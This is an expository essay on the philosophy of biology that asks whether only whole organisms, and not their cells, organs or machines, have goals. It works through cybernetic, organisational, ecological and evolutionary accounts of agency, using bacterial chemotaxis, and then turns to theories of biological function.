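# Goals in organisms, their parts and their machines

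## The claim that only whole organisms have goals

Biologists often describe living things in terms of purposes and goals. They say that a heart is for pumping blood, that a salmon swims upriver to reach the stream where it hatched, and that a white blood cell chases a bacterium. Engineers talk the same way about thermostats and guided missiles. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about which things have goals of their own and which only seem to.

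One answer draws the line around the whole organism. A dog has goals, while its liver cells, its brain and its owner's thermostat do not. The position breaks into four theses, which can stand or fall separately:

1. Whole organisms can have goals.
2. An organism's cells and brain do not have goals. They have functions, meaning jobs they do for the whole, as the heart's job is to pump blood.
3. Machines carry out human goals and have none of their own, because they are extensions of the human phenotype (the body and behaviour that an organism's genes help to produce), much as a dam is an extension of the beaver.
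4. When people speak as if a part or a machine had a goal, they are using shorthand.

This claim combines several views, and the writers closest to it each hold only some of them. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, count most whole organisms as candidates for goals, deny that status to hearts, livers and genes, and treat goal talk about those parts as a useful abbreviation. But their criterion is roughly whether a thing can keep itself going and reproduce after someone moves it to a random spot in its normal surroundings, and honey bee colonies and many cells also meet it. They deliberately say only "candidate" and don't decide whether any candidate really has a goal. They also set artefacts aside, so their argument doesn't bear directly on machines.

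In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) come closest to this claim's view of machines. They attribute any agency a machine seems to have to the people who made it, though they refer to the makers' agency rather than the human phenotype. They also hold that cells, with or without a nucleus, can be agents in a minimal sense, which is hard to reconcile with the denial that cells have goals.

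Someone can agree that a thermostat's target comes from whoever set the dial without agreeing that the thermostat is part of anyone's phenotype. They can also agree that a kidney has no goals while thinking that a kidney cell might. If white blood cells have no goals, then "the cell is chasing a bacterium" is either false or shorthand for something else, and a defender of the view has to say what.

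### Persistence and plasticity

The most influential account of goal-directedness came from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals that took off in the 1940s. Its practitioners tried to look only at behaviour. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives a clear modern statement of the account. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if, within some range, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour with both features.

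The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel's favourite example was the water in human blood, which stays at about 90%. When someone drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, and the concentration returns to its earlier level. Most of the description's appeal was that it doesn't mention minds, wishes or future states that cause present ones.

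A bacterium that swims towards oxygen passes the test. It heads for the region with more oxygen from various starting points in the water, and if a current knocks it aside, it heads there again from its new position.

A thermostat passes this test just as easily. Whether the room starts at 10 degrees or 15, it ends up near 20, and if someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. As Tugby explains, theorists in this tradition treat goal-directedness as a fact about how a system works now, so the designer's intentions don't matter. A thermostat that came together by accident would still qualify, and a weapon could turn out to be directed at innocent people whatever its designer intended.

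If goal-directed behaviour is enough for having a goal, then a thermostat has one, wherever the goal came from. Anyone who holds that only whole organisms have goals must therefore argue that having a goal takes more than such behaviour, and then show that a bacterium has whatever else is needed.

### The marble in the bowl

There is an independent reason to require more than plasticity and persistence for having a goal. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it returns there if flicked. So the marble is both plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because pendulums and almost everything else that settles into a steady state raise it too.

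Nagel saw that he could not accept the marble as goal-directed, because nearly every process would then count and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. The fact that nobody cares where the marble stops also does little to explain why it lacks a goal. Bedau points out that undiscovered forms of life surely exist, with goals that do not depend on our interest, and that caring about the marble would not give it a goal.

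Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables governing the system be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that the laws of nature allow any value of one to occur with any value of the others. The marble's variables don't meet this requirement. When a small marble of weight *W* is a short distance *x* from the centre of a round bowl of radius *R*, the force pulling it back is about *Wx/R*, so the displacement determines the force. By contrast, no general law ties the rate at which the kidneys remove water to the concentration of water in the blood, and the two match because of the way the body works.

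Nagel also used the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The linkage between them makes the two change together.

It is hard to say exactly which variables have to be independent, and Bedau considers several options. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because temperature changes its length while gravity pulls on the bob. If there must be two independent *restoring* forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath still counts. Requiring the restoring forces to work in coordination excludes the blood system, since the kidneys and the muscles respond separately to the water level. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones excludes most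 real cases, because goal-directed systems work by balancing one against the other.

Nagel's final version, which he reached after criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, allows for this. It requires the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that if the bowl is smashed, pushing the marble among the shards no longer produces a matching pull towards the centre. The original balance therefore depended on the structure of the bowl, just as the engine's depends on the linkage. Likewise, *R* in the formula for the marble is a fact about the bowl, not a law of nature.

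The marble therefore counts as having a goal again. Bedau argues that no purely descriptive condition will exclude it, and that the cyberneticians were wrong to try to leave value out of the account. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, also thinks the behavioural approach has failed, but mainly because behaviour does not determine what a system's goal is. A salmon may be heading for a stream that has dried up. It then has a goal that it will never reach, and that no record of its successes could reveal. He suggests that the best hope is to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. If that fails, we may have to admit that we project goals onto a variety of processes because they remind us of deliberate action.

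Persistence and plasticity still describe a pattern worth naming, but the pattern is not enough for having a goal. Feedback alone is therefore not enough to show that a cell or a thermostat has goals. It is also not enough to show that organisms have them, which would have been the easiest proof for defenders of the organism-only view.

### Teleology, teleonomy and function

Teleology is the explanation of something by the end it serves. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced "teleonomy" in 1958 to describe the purposive behaviour of evolved organisms without implying that evolution itself follows a plan. The term's usage has since changed. For Bourrat and Barron, a teleonomic explanation uses goal talk as shorthand and leaves open whether the system really has a goal. A full mechanical account of the heart, including fluid flow in elastic vessels and the biochemistry of muscle, would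 fill a book. It is often enough to say that "the heart is for pumping blood", without attributing a goal to the heart. Even for organisms, they accept teleology only in a weak sense, on which physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything the organism does.

A goal is also different from a function. Okasha notes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, since antlers are structures and not activities. A behaviour can have both a goal and a function, and the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant, and experimenters can use lamps to confirm that the animals are responding to light. The philosopher Larry Wright, who introduced the example in 1973, took constant light to be the goal and a steady oxygen supply to be the function. Okasha thinks Wright had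 the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators, but that benefit would still be different from the goal of constant light.

### Four senses of "agent"

An agent is roughly a system that pursues goals by its own activity. Authors disagree widely about what else is required, and some require less. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at Bristol, distinguishes four senses of the word.

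- A *minimal* agent does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. A rat that moves its paw to a lever qualifies. If a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it, the rat has done nothing.
- An *intelligent* agent, in the sense of AI textbooks, senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. A bird that migrates when the temperature falls is one, and so is a thermostat.
- A *rational* agent, in the economist's sense, chooses consistently enough (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) that an observer can describe it as maximising some quantity. A butterfly choosing a plant to lay its eggs on might meet this standard, whatever is or isn't going on in its head.
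- An *intentional* agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions, like a person who crosses the road to buy bread. A bacterium does not.

None of these four senses of "agent" includes all organisms and excludes their parts. Hearts beat and cells divide, so they are minimal agents. Cells and the immune system are intelligent agents by the textbook standard. The economist's sense covers things that make choices, which many organisms arguably never do, and the intentional sense excludes most living things. Okasha concludes that all four leave out autonomy, which seems to be what people have in mind when they distinguish organisms from other flexible, goal-directed systems. So anyone who says that organisms are agents and their parts are not needs to supply another sense of the word.

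He also separates two motives for using the word in biology. One is to say what distinguishes organisms even from their own organs. An animal, unlike its spleen, learns about its surroundings and chooses where to go. People with this motive usually mean that organisms really are agents, and their claim would apply equally to an organism made in a laboratory.

The other motive is to work out why evolution produced a certain behaviour. Female rats kill malformed pups, and a biologist might explain this by saying that the mother knows the pup will not survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it. The explanation can be good even if the rat never has such a thought. But the same kind of explanation also works for genes, as when Richard Dawkins treats a gene variant as an agent trying to maximise its number of copies. The usefulness of such an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the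 thing described has a goal.

### Why the dispute came back

For some decades philosophers of biology wrote much more about functions than about goals. Okasha suggests this may be partly because cybernetics had lost its prominence. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin, a developmental biologist, and Dennett, a philosopher of mind, urged biologists to treat cells and tissues, as well as organisms, as "agents with agendas" (Levin and Dennett 2020). Biologists had long worried about seeing goals where there are none. Levin and Dennett agreed that this is a mistake, since Newton's laws are enough to predict what a ball at the top of a hill will do, but argued that the opposite mistake, which they called teleophobia, does harm too. Newton's laws are useless for predicting what a mouse on the same hill will do, and a biologist who refuses to see goals in a system that has them will miss the most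 efficient ways to control it. They also argued for a continuum instead of a line between "real" human goals and "as if" goals everywhere else. Part of their case is a prediction about which experiments will work, which makes it harder to dismiss than a proposal about terminology.

In reply, Bourrat and Barron warn against "teleophilia", the habit of ascribing goals to everything. They are surprised that Dennett, who usually justified talk of goals by its usefulness for prediction, put his name to an essay that sometimes seems to treat the goals as real. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued in 2025 that biological agency is "a concept without a research program". The biologist Sonia Sultan, whom they criticize, answers that they misread her, and that by agency she means something testable and entirely physical that involves no conscious desire. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*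 described the dispute in July 2026. Okasha told the magazine that "agency" very often seems to be just a fancy synonym for plasticity. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist who thinks all living organisms can act for reasons of their own, agreed that a key question is what the concept gives biologists that they could not get without it.

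## Why a whole organism might count as an agent

Thermostats and marbles show persistence and plasticity too, so anyone who thinks organisms really have goals has to point to something more. Philosophers of biology have made three main suggestions: that an organism's parts continually make one another, that an organism responds to its surroundings according to what they offer it, and that natural selection has given its traits a common purpose. A bacterium swimming towards food is a good case for comparing these suggestions, because biologists know in detail how it does this and few people believe it has thoughts.

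### How a bacterium swims towards food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims with several flagella, thin spiral filaments each turned by a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight path for about a second. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

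The cell has no way to aim a run. It gets closer to food by changing how often it tumbles:

1. Receptor proteins at the cell's surface pick up nutrient molecules from the water.
2. When the receptors hold few nutrient molecules, an enzyme called CheA is very active. It adds phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which then travels to the motors and makes clockwise turning, and therefore tumbling, more likely.
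3. If the nutrient becomes more concentrated, the receptors pick up more of it and CheA becomes less active. Another protein quickly removes the phosphate from CheY, so the cell tumbles less and its run lasts longer.
4. Over the next few seconds, other enzymes attach methyl groups to the receptors. CheA then returns to its usual level of activity, even if the concentration stays high.

The receptors adjust slowly, which works as a short memory, so the rate of tumbling depends on whether the concentration has recently gone up and hardly at all on how high it is. Runs that happen to go up the gradient last longer than runs that go down it, so the cell drifts towards the food, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

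### Parts that make one another

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, leading defenders of the organisational approach, base agency on the fact that organisms keep themselves in existence. Their central idea is organisational closure, or "closure of constraints". Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, explains it by distinguishing processes from constraints. A process is a physical or chemical change, such as the breakdown of sugar. A constraint affects a process but stays the same over the period in question, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. The same thing can be both, as an amoeba's membrane is. It controls what enters and leaves the cell, but over a longer period the cell constantly rebuilds it.

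A set of constraints is closed if each one depends for its existence on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it. The members must also do different jobs that fit together. Closure concerns only how the parts are organised, and the system still needs a steady supply of matter and energy from outside.

The bacterium's membrane keeps more protons outside the cell than inside. Protons flowing back in drive the flagellar motors and the production of ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's chemistry. Enzymes use the ATP to build membrane, flagella and more enzymes. The flagella carry the cell to the glucose that supplies all these processes.

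The argument from closure to agency goes roughly like this:

1. An organism's parts produce and maintain one another, so the organism goes on existing only because of what it does.
2. If a system goes on existing only because of what it does, then its own maintenance is a goal for it, and nobody else has to supply that goal.
3. A system with such a goal is an agent if it regulates its dealings with its surroundings in ways that help to achieve it.
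4. Organisms do this.
5. So organisms are agents.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A bacterium that stops working soon falls apart, whereas a stone doesn't have to do anything to remain a stone. Defenders of closure conclude that the bacterium ought to do certain things, in the modest sense that it will cease to exist if it doesn't. The same isn't true of the marble, which would still be a marble halfway up the bowl.

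A candle flame is a harder case because it melts the wax and draws in the air it needs. But a flame has no distinct parts that do different jobs and rebuild one another. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda credits the organisational approach with separating living cells from flames and hurricanes.

Closure alone doesn't make a system an agent, since a system could maintain itself without acting on its surroundings. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions an agent must meet.

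- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A bacterium builds the membrane that separates it from the water, so an observer doesn't have to decide where it ends.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system itself, and not only its environment, sometimes changes how the two interact. A bacterium that drifts in a current does not meet this condition while it drifts, but one that turns its flagella does.
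- *Normativity*: these changes can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A muscle spasm starts inside the body, but there is nothing for it to succeed at. A run that brings the bacterium to food succeeds by the standard of keeping the bacterium alive.

Writers in this tradition disagree about how much of an organism's activity counts as agency. Moreno distinguishes the processes that make up the organism from those that manage its relations with its environment, and he counts only the second group as agency, so swimming would count but building a membrane would not. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, include internal processes as well, such as a cell changing the mix of fats in its membrane to keep it from becoming too stiff or too fluid. They hold that there is no life without agency. With agency defined this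 broadly, "organisms are agents" is close to being true by definition, and calling an organism an agent adds little to calling it alive.

Closure gives us a reason to call reaching the glucose a success, which the story about CheY did not. But an organism can survive without succeeding. *E. coli* that cannot steer grow well in a shaken flask of broth, where there is food in every direction. Fulda makes a similar objection with an animal trying to catch an insect. Catching it is plainly the animal's goal, but the animal won't die if this insect gets away, so catching it is not a condition of the animal's existence. Organisms can also malfunction for years without dying.

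Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, address this kind of case by treating particular goals as temporary patterns that an organism's sensing and movement settle into. They link these goals, through chains of means and ends, to the maintenance of the whole organism. Catching one insect could then be a goal because it is part of a way of living that keeps the animal going, even if the animal could survive missing that insect. This seems right, but it weakens the original argument, which based its standard of success on the fact that the system would otherwise cease to exist.

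### Responding to what the surroundings offer

Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda define agency by how an organism deals with its surroundings, and leave open how the organism is built. In their account, a *goal* is a state that a system reaches with persistence and plasticity. A *repertoire* is the set of responses the system can make. An *affordance* is a feature of the surroundings that helps or hinders a particular organism in using its repertoire to reach the goal. An agent favours some responses over others according to the affordances it meets.

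Glucose has the same chemical structure whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only for an organism with the right metabolism, such as the bacterium. The bacterium moves by runs and tumbles, and a rise in glucose changes the balance between them. Fulda concludes that the bacterium swims up the gradient in order to get glucose. He takes its agency to be a property of the bacterium and its surroundings together, so it can't be found in the proteins alone.

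Rosslenbroich and colleagues explain that Walsh frames the contrast as one between two kinds of theory. In Newtonian physics, the forces and laws that govern an object exist independently of it, whereas an agent helps to create the conditions it responds to. In chemotaxis, for example, bacteria that eat the sugar around them steepen the gradient they then follow.

The ecological argument can be put in three steps:

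1. If the best explanation of something has to mention a property, we have good reason to think that the property is real.
2. The best explanation of much of what organisms do has to mention their goals, because only the goals account for what the organisms would have done if things had been different.
3. So we have good reason to think that organisms really have goals, and that they are agents when they pursue them by responding to affordances.

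Fulda illustrates premise 2 with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. Whichever way the gazelle had jumped, the cheetah would have turned the same way. The animal tends to produce the response its goal requires in the circumstances. Researchers can test for this pattern by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same, or by comparing animals with different goals in the same circumstances, and seeing whether the behaviour changes to suit.

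The bacterium fits the pattern less well than the cheetah. When researchers delete the gene for CheY, the motors turn only anticlockwise and the cell swims on without steering. It has no second way to find the glucose, although Fulda says that if one pathway had failed, the cell would have drawn on some alternative from its repertoire. *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism that lives in ponds, is a better example. Fulda notes that it has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order.

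The ecological account also has trouble ruling out the thermostat as an agent. A marble in a bowl can do only one thing, so it arguably has no repertoire, but a thermostat can turn the heating on or off and does so according to the temperature. Fulda says that a machine's goals come from its design and are therefore not its own. That may be true, but it is a point about the machine's origin, and an account based on behaviour alone needs further argument to rely on it.

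### Traits with a common purpose

Okasha approaches organisms from evolution, in a book that he published in 2018. Suppose a biologist says that a bird is trying to raise as many chicks as it can. For this to make sense, the bird's song, nest building and feeding habits have to push in roughly the same direction. If half of its traits promoted one outcome and the other half worked against it, there would be no overall goal to ascribe to the bird. Okasha calls the condition unity of purpose, and his argument is roughly:

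1. It makes sense to treat something as an agent with an overall goal only if its traits mostly contribute to that goal, without much conflict among them.
2. Natural selection between organisms favours traits that help their bearers to survive and reproduce, so it tends to produce organisms whose traits share this end.
3. So it usually makes sense to treat an organism as an agent whose overall goal is to survive and reproduce.

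This conclusion is weaker than the other two because it allows biologists to treat organisms as agents without establishing that they are agents. Fulda leaves out Okasha's account for this reason and compares only accounts on which agency is real.

Unity of purpose accounts for reproduction, which closure leaves out. When an *E. coli* cell divides, the original cell is gone, so division is hard to describe as helping to maintain that cell. Selection for a shared end also explains why the parts of the chemotaxis system match so well, and why *E. coli* makes fewer flagella when it has plenty of glucose. Flagella take a lot of energy to build and run, and a well-fed cell needs them less.

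But selection acts on things inside the cell too. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves separately from the chromosome. Some plasmids contain genes for a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote. If a daughter cell doesn't inherit the plasmid, the antidote runs out while the poison is still there, and the cell dies or stops growing. This helps the plasmid persist, so even in a bacterium, selection can favor a part that harms the rest of the cell.

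A project description from the John Templeton Foundation goes further and denies that real organisms are unified agents. It cites the mutations that build up in a body, which can lead to cancer, and the microbes that live in the guts of mammals, and it calls this internal diversity an evolved feature that organisms need in order to work properly. But an organism's parts can be diverse without being in conflict. Gut bacteria that help their host digest food have a different ancestry from the host's own cells, but in that respect they and the host have a common interest. Okasha's premise requires only that conflict be fairly limited. The examples do show that unity comes in degrees, so the case for treating something as an agent must too.

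### Fulda's two requirements

Fulda thinks a scientific account of agency has to meet two requirements. The first, *causal location*, is that the account must say, without mentioning goals or agency, what physical arrangement makes something an agent. Agents move matter, so if they didn't consist of ordinary physical causes, they would have to act on the physical world from outside it. The second, *explanatory indispensability*, is that goals must explain something that a description of the causes cannot. If describing CheA and CheY is enough to explain everything the bacterium does, calling it an agent adds nothing.

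He argues that the organisational approach meets the requirement of causal location but not that of indispensability. It identifies goals with the effects that keep a system in existence, so explaining something by its goal becomes just another causal explanation. He thinks the relation between a means and a goal differs from that between a cause and its effect. Several means might serve a goal equally well, and the goal explains why the organism would switch to another if circumstances changed.

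The ecological account has the opposite problem. Goals are central to its explanations, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the organism, and it defines its three main terms by one another. It therefore gives no physical test for agency and no sharp boundary between agents and other systems.

Fulda traces the disagreement to two ways of saying what something is. One is by its structure, as when a lump of metal counts as gold because of the number of protons in its atoms, however it looks. The other is by its behaviour, as when physicists call honey, water and milk viscous because of the way they resist flowing, even though they are very different mixtures of molecules. Defenders of closure look for the structure that defines agency, while Walsh treats agency more like viscosity.

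Fulda prefers to model agency on viscosity and proposes combining the accounts in two steps. Researchers would first identify agency by its pattern of behaviour, using goals, repertoires and affordances. They would then use closure to explain how living things produce that pattern, without making closure part of the definition of agency.

This division of labour is sensible and explains why the two camps so often talk past each other. But the comparison with viscosity supports only part of Fulda's conclusion. It shows that a large-scale property can be real and useful even though many different materials can have it. Unlike goals, however, viscosity has no standards of success, and physicists can calculate it from the motion of molecules in simple cases such as thin gases. So the comparison gives no reason to think goals explain something that causes could not.

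### The case that agency is an empty concept

In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*), DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that biologists should do without the idea that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that this idea could advance experimental research.

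They begin with goal-directedness, which they think is simply adaptation except in animals with complex brains. Bacteria that moved towards food left more descendants, so bacteria today move towards food. If organisms had goals beyond this, we should be able to find cases where those goals diverge from the effects of selection. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, where the eggs are wasted. Selection explains this too, because in the past a flat surface that looked like water usually was water. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* similarly swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, presumably because molecules that fit its receptors were usually worth approaching.

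DiFrisco and Gawne agree with Okasha that behaviour can't settle which goal a system has. Animals reliably die, whatever their starting point, but it would be odd to call death their goal. Sonia Sultan and her colleagues try to exclude such cases by requiring that the system reach its end state through *adaptive* responses. DiFrisco and Gawne ask how anyone could recognise an adaptive response without appealing to natural selection. Male antechinuses, which are small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they suffer internal bleeding and die soon afterwards. This would look self-destructive to most observers, and we would have to count the males' offspring to find out whether it is adaptive.

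The science writer Philip Ball responds that evolution gives organisms their goals and does not explain them away. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’* he points out that evolution also produced eyes, and nobody would accept an explanation of vision that left out optics and neuroscience. Knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares doesn't tell us whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare. That depends on how hungry the fox is, how dangerous the chase looks and whether it has young to look after.

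Part of this criticism doesn't apply to DiFrisco and Gawne, who say that selection explains why organisms have such behaviour and mechanisms explain how it works. Ball makes a stronger point when he says that a product of selection can still be a real feature of the organism. He then extends the point to a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, which he describes as pursuing its host much as a fox pursues a hare. This is less convincing, because phages can't swim and only drift until they bump into a bacterium. The example rather supports DiFrisco and Gawne's warning that people see pursuit where there is none.

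Closure offers a better way to choose between possible goals. An organism reliably ends up dead, but its activities continue because they lead to nourishment, not because they lead to death. Closure therefore identifies nourishment as the goal without appealing to evolutionary history. It can't make sense of mating in the male antechinus, though, because mating brings his own organisation to an end. Natural selection still accounts better for goals like that one.

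### Explanations without mechanisms

Sultan and her colleagues also argue that explaining an organism requires working from the whole system down to its components, because the same component behaves differently in different contexts. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that biologists deal with context by including more of it in the mechanism. What a stem cell becomes depends on signals from the surrounding tissue, and researchers study those signals the same way they study the cell's genes.

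Influence from a higher level to a lower one can be mechanical too. In a nerve cell, channel proteins let charged particles through the membrane, which changes the voltage across it, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels. We can explain this without calling the voltage an agent. DiFrisco and Gawne likewise argue that saying a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing doesn't help anyone predict when healing will fail, such as when a tumour forms.

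Ball largely agrees about mechanisms, but thinks it is a mistake to treat agency as a rival explanation. In his view, agency is the name of something that mechanisms produce. Ice still melts even though physicists can describe how its water molecules break free of one another as it warms.

Bourrat and Barron reach a similar position, accepting a weak teleology for organisms that they base on the distinction between weak and strong emergence. Philosophers call a higher-level phenomenon weakly emergent if lower-level facts could in principle explain it, and strongly emergent if they could not. Weak teleology is the counterpart of weak emergence, while strong teleology would require phenomena that only goals could explain. They regard strong teleology as mysterious and exclude it from biology.

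They also say the weak notion is meant to capture the difference between a bacterium, which can keep itself going and reproduce, and a soup of the same fats, proteins and nucleic acids, which cannot. That difference is real even though it has a physical explanation. DiFrisco and Gawne's objections to non-mechanistic explanation don't apply to weak teleology, because it doesn't offer that kind of explanation.

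The distinction creates more of a problem for Fulda. He accepts that agents consist only of physical parts, yet he insists that explanations in terms of goals are irreducible. Bourrat and Barron suspect that claims of irreducibility in principle often bring in something that physics doesn't allow, and the evidence from chemotaxis justifies their caution. Fulda says that a causal account leaves out what the bacterium would have done in other conditions. But anyone who understands the receptors, CheY and the motors can work out what would happen if the glucose were on the other side, though they could make the same prediction much more quickly from the bacterium's goal.

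A defender of weak teleology still has to show that talk of goals is useful. Bourrat and Barron think it saves effort and suggests hypotheses, but they also describe a case where it misled biologists, who once thought the role of worker bees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring. This view hid how much the workers collectively control her.

In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) make a more ambitious case, defending goal-directed descriptions of living and engineered systems because researchers can test them and use them to discover new capabilities. This is the right kind of reply to the charge that agency has no research programme, because Levin and Resnik accept DiFrisco and Gawne's demand for results. To meet that demand fully, defenders of agency would need discoveries that researchers working with mechanisms and natural selection would probably have missed.

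### The organism as a cause

DiFrisco and Gawne's last argument concerns self-determination. Advocates of agency often say that an organism takes part in its own development. DiFrisco and Gawne find this hard to understand, because development is just the organism going through its life cycle, and it is unclear how an organism could fail to take part. A medical patient can take part in her treatment or leave it to the doctors, but that contrast makes sense because the treatment is separate from her and she has a choice about it.

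They also doubt that an experiment could ever detect the whole organism causing anything. In mammals, a small group of nerve cells largely controls the daily rhythm of sleep and waking. A researcher can disturb those cells and see what changes. But nobody can disturb the whole animal without disturbing its parts, so no experiment could show that the whole, rather than its parts, was responsible.

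They suggest replacing the notion of choice with *multistability*, meaning that a system has several stable patterns of activity and can switch between them. *E. coli* turns on the genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. Some fluids and chemical mixtures also switch between stable patterns, and few people would call those agents, even if someone could call the bacterium's switch a decision. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it across biology risks crediting all living things with hidden self-awareness. Fulda answers, much as Sultan does, that biological agency is a technical notion that doesn't presuppose a mind. That is a fair reply to the worry about self-awareness, as long as people who use the notion keep to its technical meaning.

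Cuciniello has the best answer to the point about wholes. On the organisational approach, the whole is the network of relations between the parts, not an extra cause acting on them. The heart depends on the whole in the sense that it depends on the lungs, the blood vessels and the other parts, which depend on it in turn. DiFrisco and Gawne allow that this interdependence may be a defensible form of holism, though they don't think it needs the word "agency". Closure also gives a reason to treat a bacterium differently from a chemical mixture that switches between patterns, because the mixture has no specialised parts that build one another.

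Cuciniello thinks the philosopher Teufel raises a more serious objection. An organism maintains itself only if the whole that does the maintaining is the same as the whole that results. But a bacterium constantly replaces its molecules, and a thing made of different parts is, strictly speaking, a different thing. One collection of molecules would then simply cause the next, which is ordinary mechanism without circular causation.

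Her reply is that the relations between the constraints persist while the material passes through. This works for an adult organism that stays much the same from week to week, but less well for a caterpillar turning into a butterfly, because many of the relations change too. Cuciniello concludes that closure can ground a scientifically respectable teleology of self-maintenance, but that its defenders have not yet managed to extend this to development.

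Even the successful part of the argument doesn't single out whole organisms, which the organism-only view needs it to do. The textbook example of closure is a single living cell, and a multicellular body contains many cells. Fulda says that parts of organisms also pursue their own goals, and one of his examples is a white blood cell chasing a bacterium. So anyone who accepts either account for free-living bacteria needs another premise to explain why it doesn't apply to an animal's cells.

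## Functions of parts and goals of wholes

The missing premise might be that an animal's cells and organs have functions. Once we know that a heart is for pumping blood, it seems unnecessary to add that the heart is trying to pump it. Whether this is a good reason to deny that parts have goals depends on what a function is, and philosophers disagree about that.

A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise, adds to the body's weight and takes up room between the lungs, but only the pumping seems to be its function. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, lists what philosophers usually ask of a theory of function. It should separate functions from lucky side effects. For example, deterring flies may be a function of zebra stripes, but entertaining safari guests is not. The theory should also help explain why the part exists and allow for malfunction, so that a heart that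 fails to pump can still have the function of pumping.

### Why the part is there

Larry Wright, who introduced the plankton example, proposed a simple definition in 1973. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Under Wright's definition, pumping blood is a function of the heart because it meets two conditions. Vertebrates have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the blood circulates because the hearts are there. Making noise meets only the second condition, since hearts make noise but are not there because of it. The definition also covers tools, as a mousetrap has a spring because the spring snaps the bar shut. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the literature of the previous twenty years had refined Wright's idea, even where its writers denied doing so.

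Wright's definition depends heavily on the word "because". In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) objects that Wright never explains the sense in which hearts are there because they pump but not because they thump. Most of us can use "because" correctly in such sentences, but we can use "function" correctly too, so Wright has defined one word that needs explaining using another that also needs explaining.

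If "because" means ordinary causation, the definition covers too much. Christopher Boorse, replying to Wright in 1976, described a man with little motivation whose obesity keeps him from exercising, which in turn keeps him obese. His obesity persists because of something it does, but nobody thinks preventing exercise is its function.

### Effects that natural selection favoured

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the most influential versions of the selected-effect theory around 1990. They used natural selection to say what kind of "because" is involved. A trait's function is an effect for which past selection favoured it. Rama quotes a general definition by the philosopher Marc Artiga, which doesn't require that selection act on genes. A trait T has the function F if and only if F was an effect of T and four conditions hold:

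1. Individuals reproduced, and their offspring tended to resemble them.
2. Some individuals had a T that did F, and others did not.
3. Those that had one reproduced more successfully than those that did not.
4. F helped to cause that success.

Suppose some early vertebrates had well-developed hearts, while others had simpler vessels that pumped less well. The first group left more offspring because their blood circulated better, so pumping meets all four conditions. The heart's noise may well meet the first three, since the animals with the strongest hearts probably also had the loudest, but it fails the fourth because it didn't help them breed.

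Cummins had already argued that natural selection cannot explain why an organism has a particular part. Many single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that collects and expels excess water. Some marine species have one too, although they tend to lose water. Cummins thinks the vacuole's presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both cases, so the explanation can't be that it removes excess water. An organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and its success in life doesn't change the genes it inherited.

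That is true of a single organism, but selected-effect theorists usually want to explain why a trait persists over generations. A particular horse has a heart because of the genes it got from its parents, and its parents had those genes because earlier animals with working hearts survived long enough to breed. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* likewise argues against Cummins that a structure's function can help to explain causally why it is present, even in organisms that evolved. The marine vacuole fits this argument if it's a leftover from freshwater ancestors, although it would then no longer do the job that explains why it is there.

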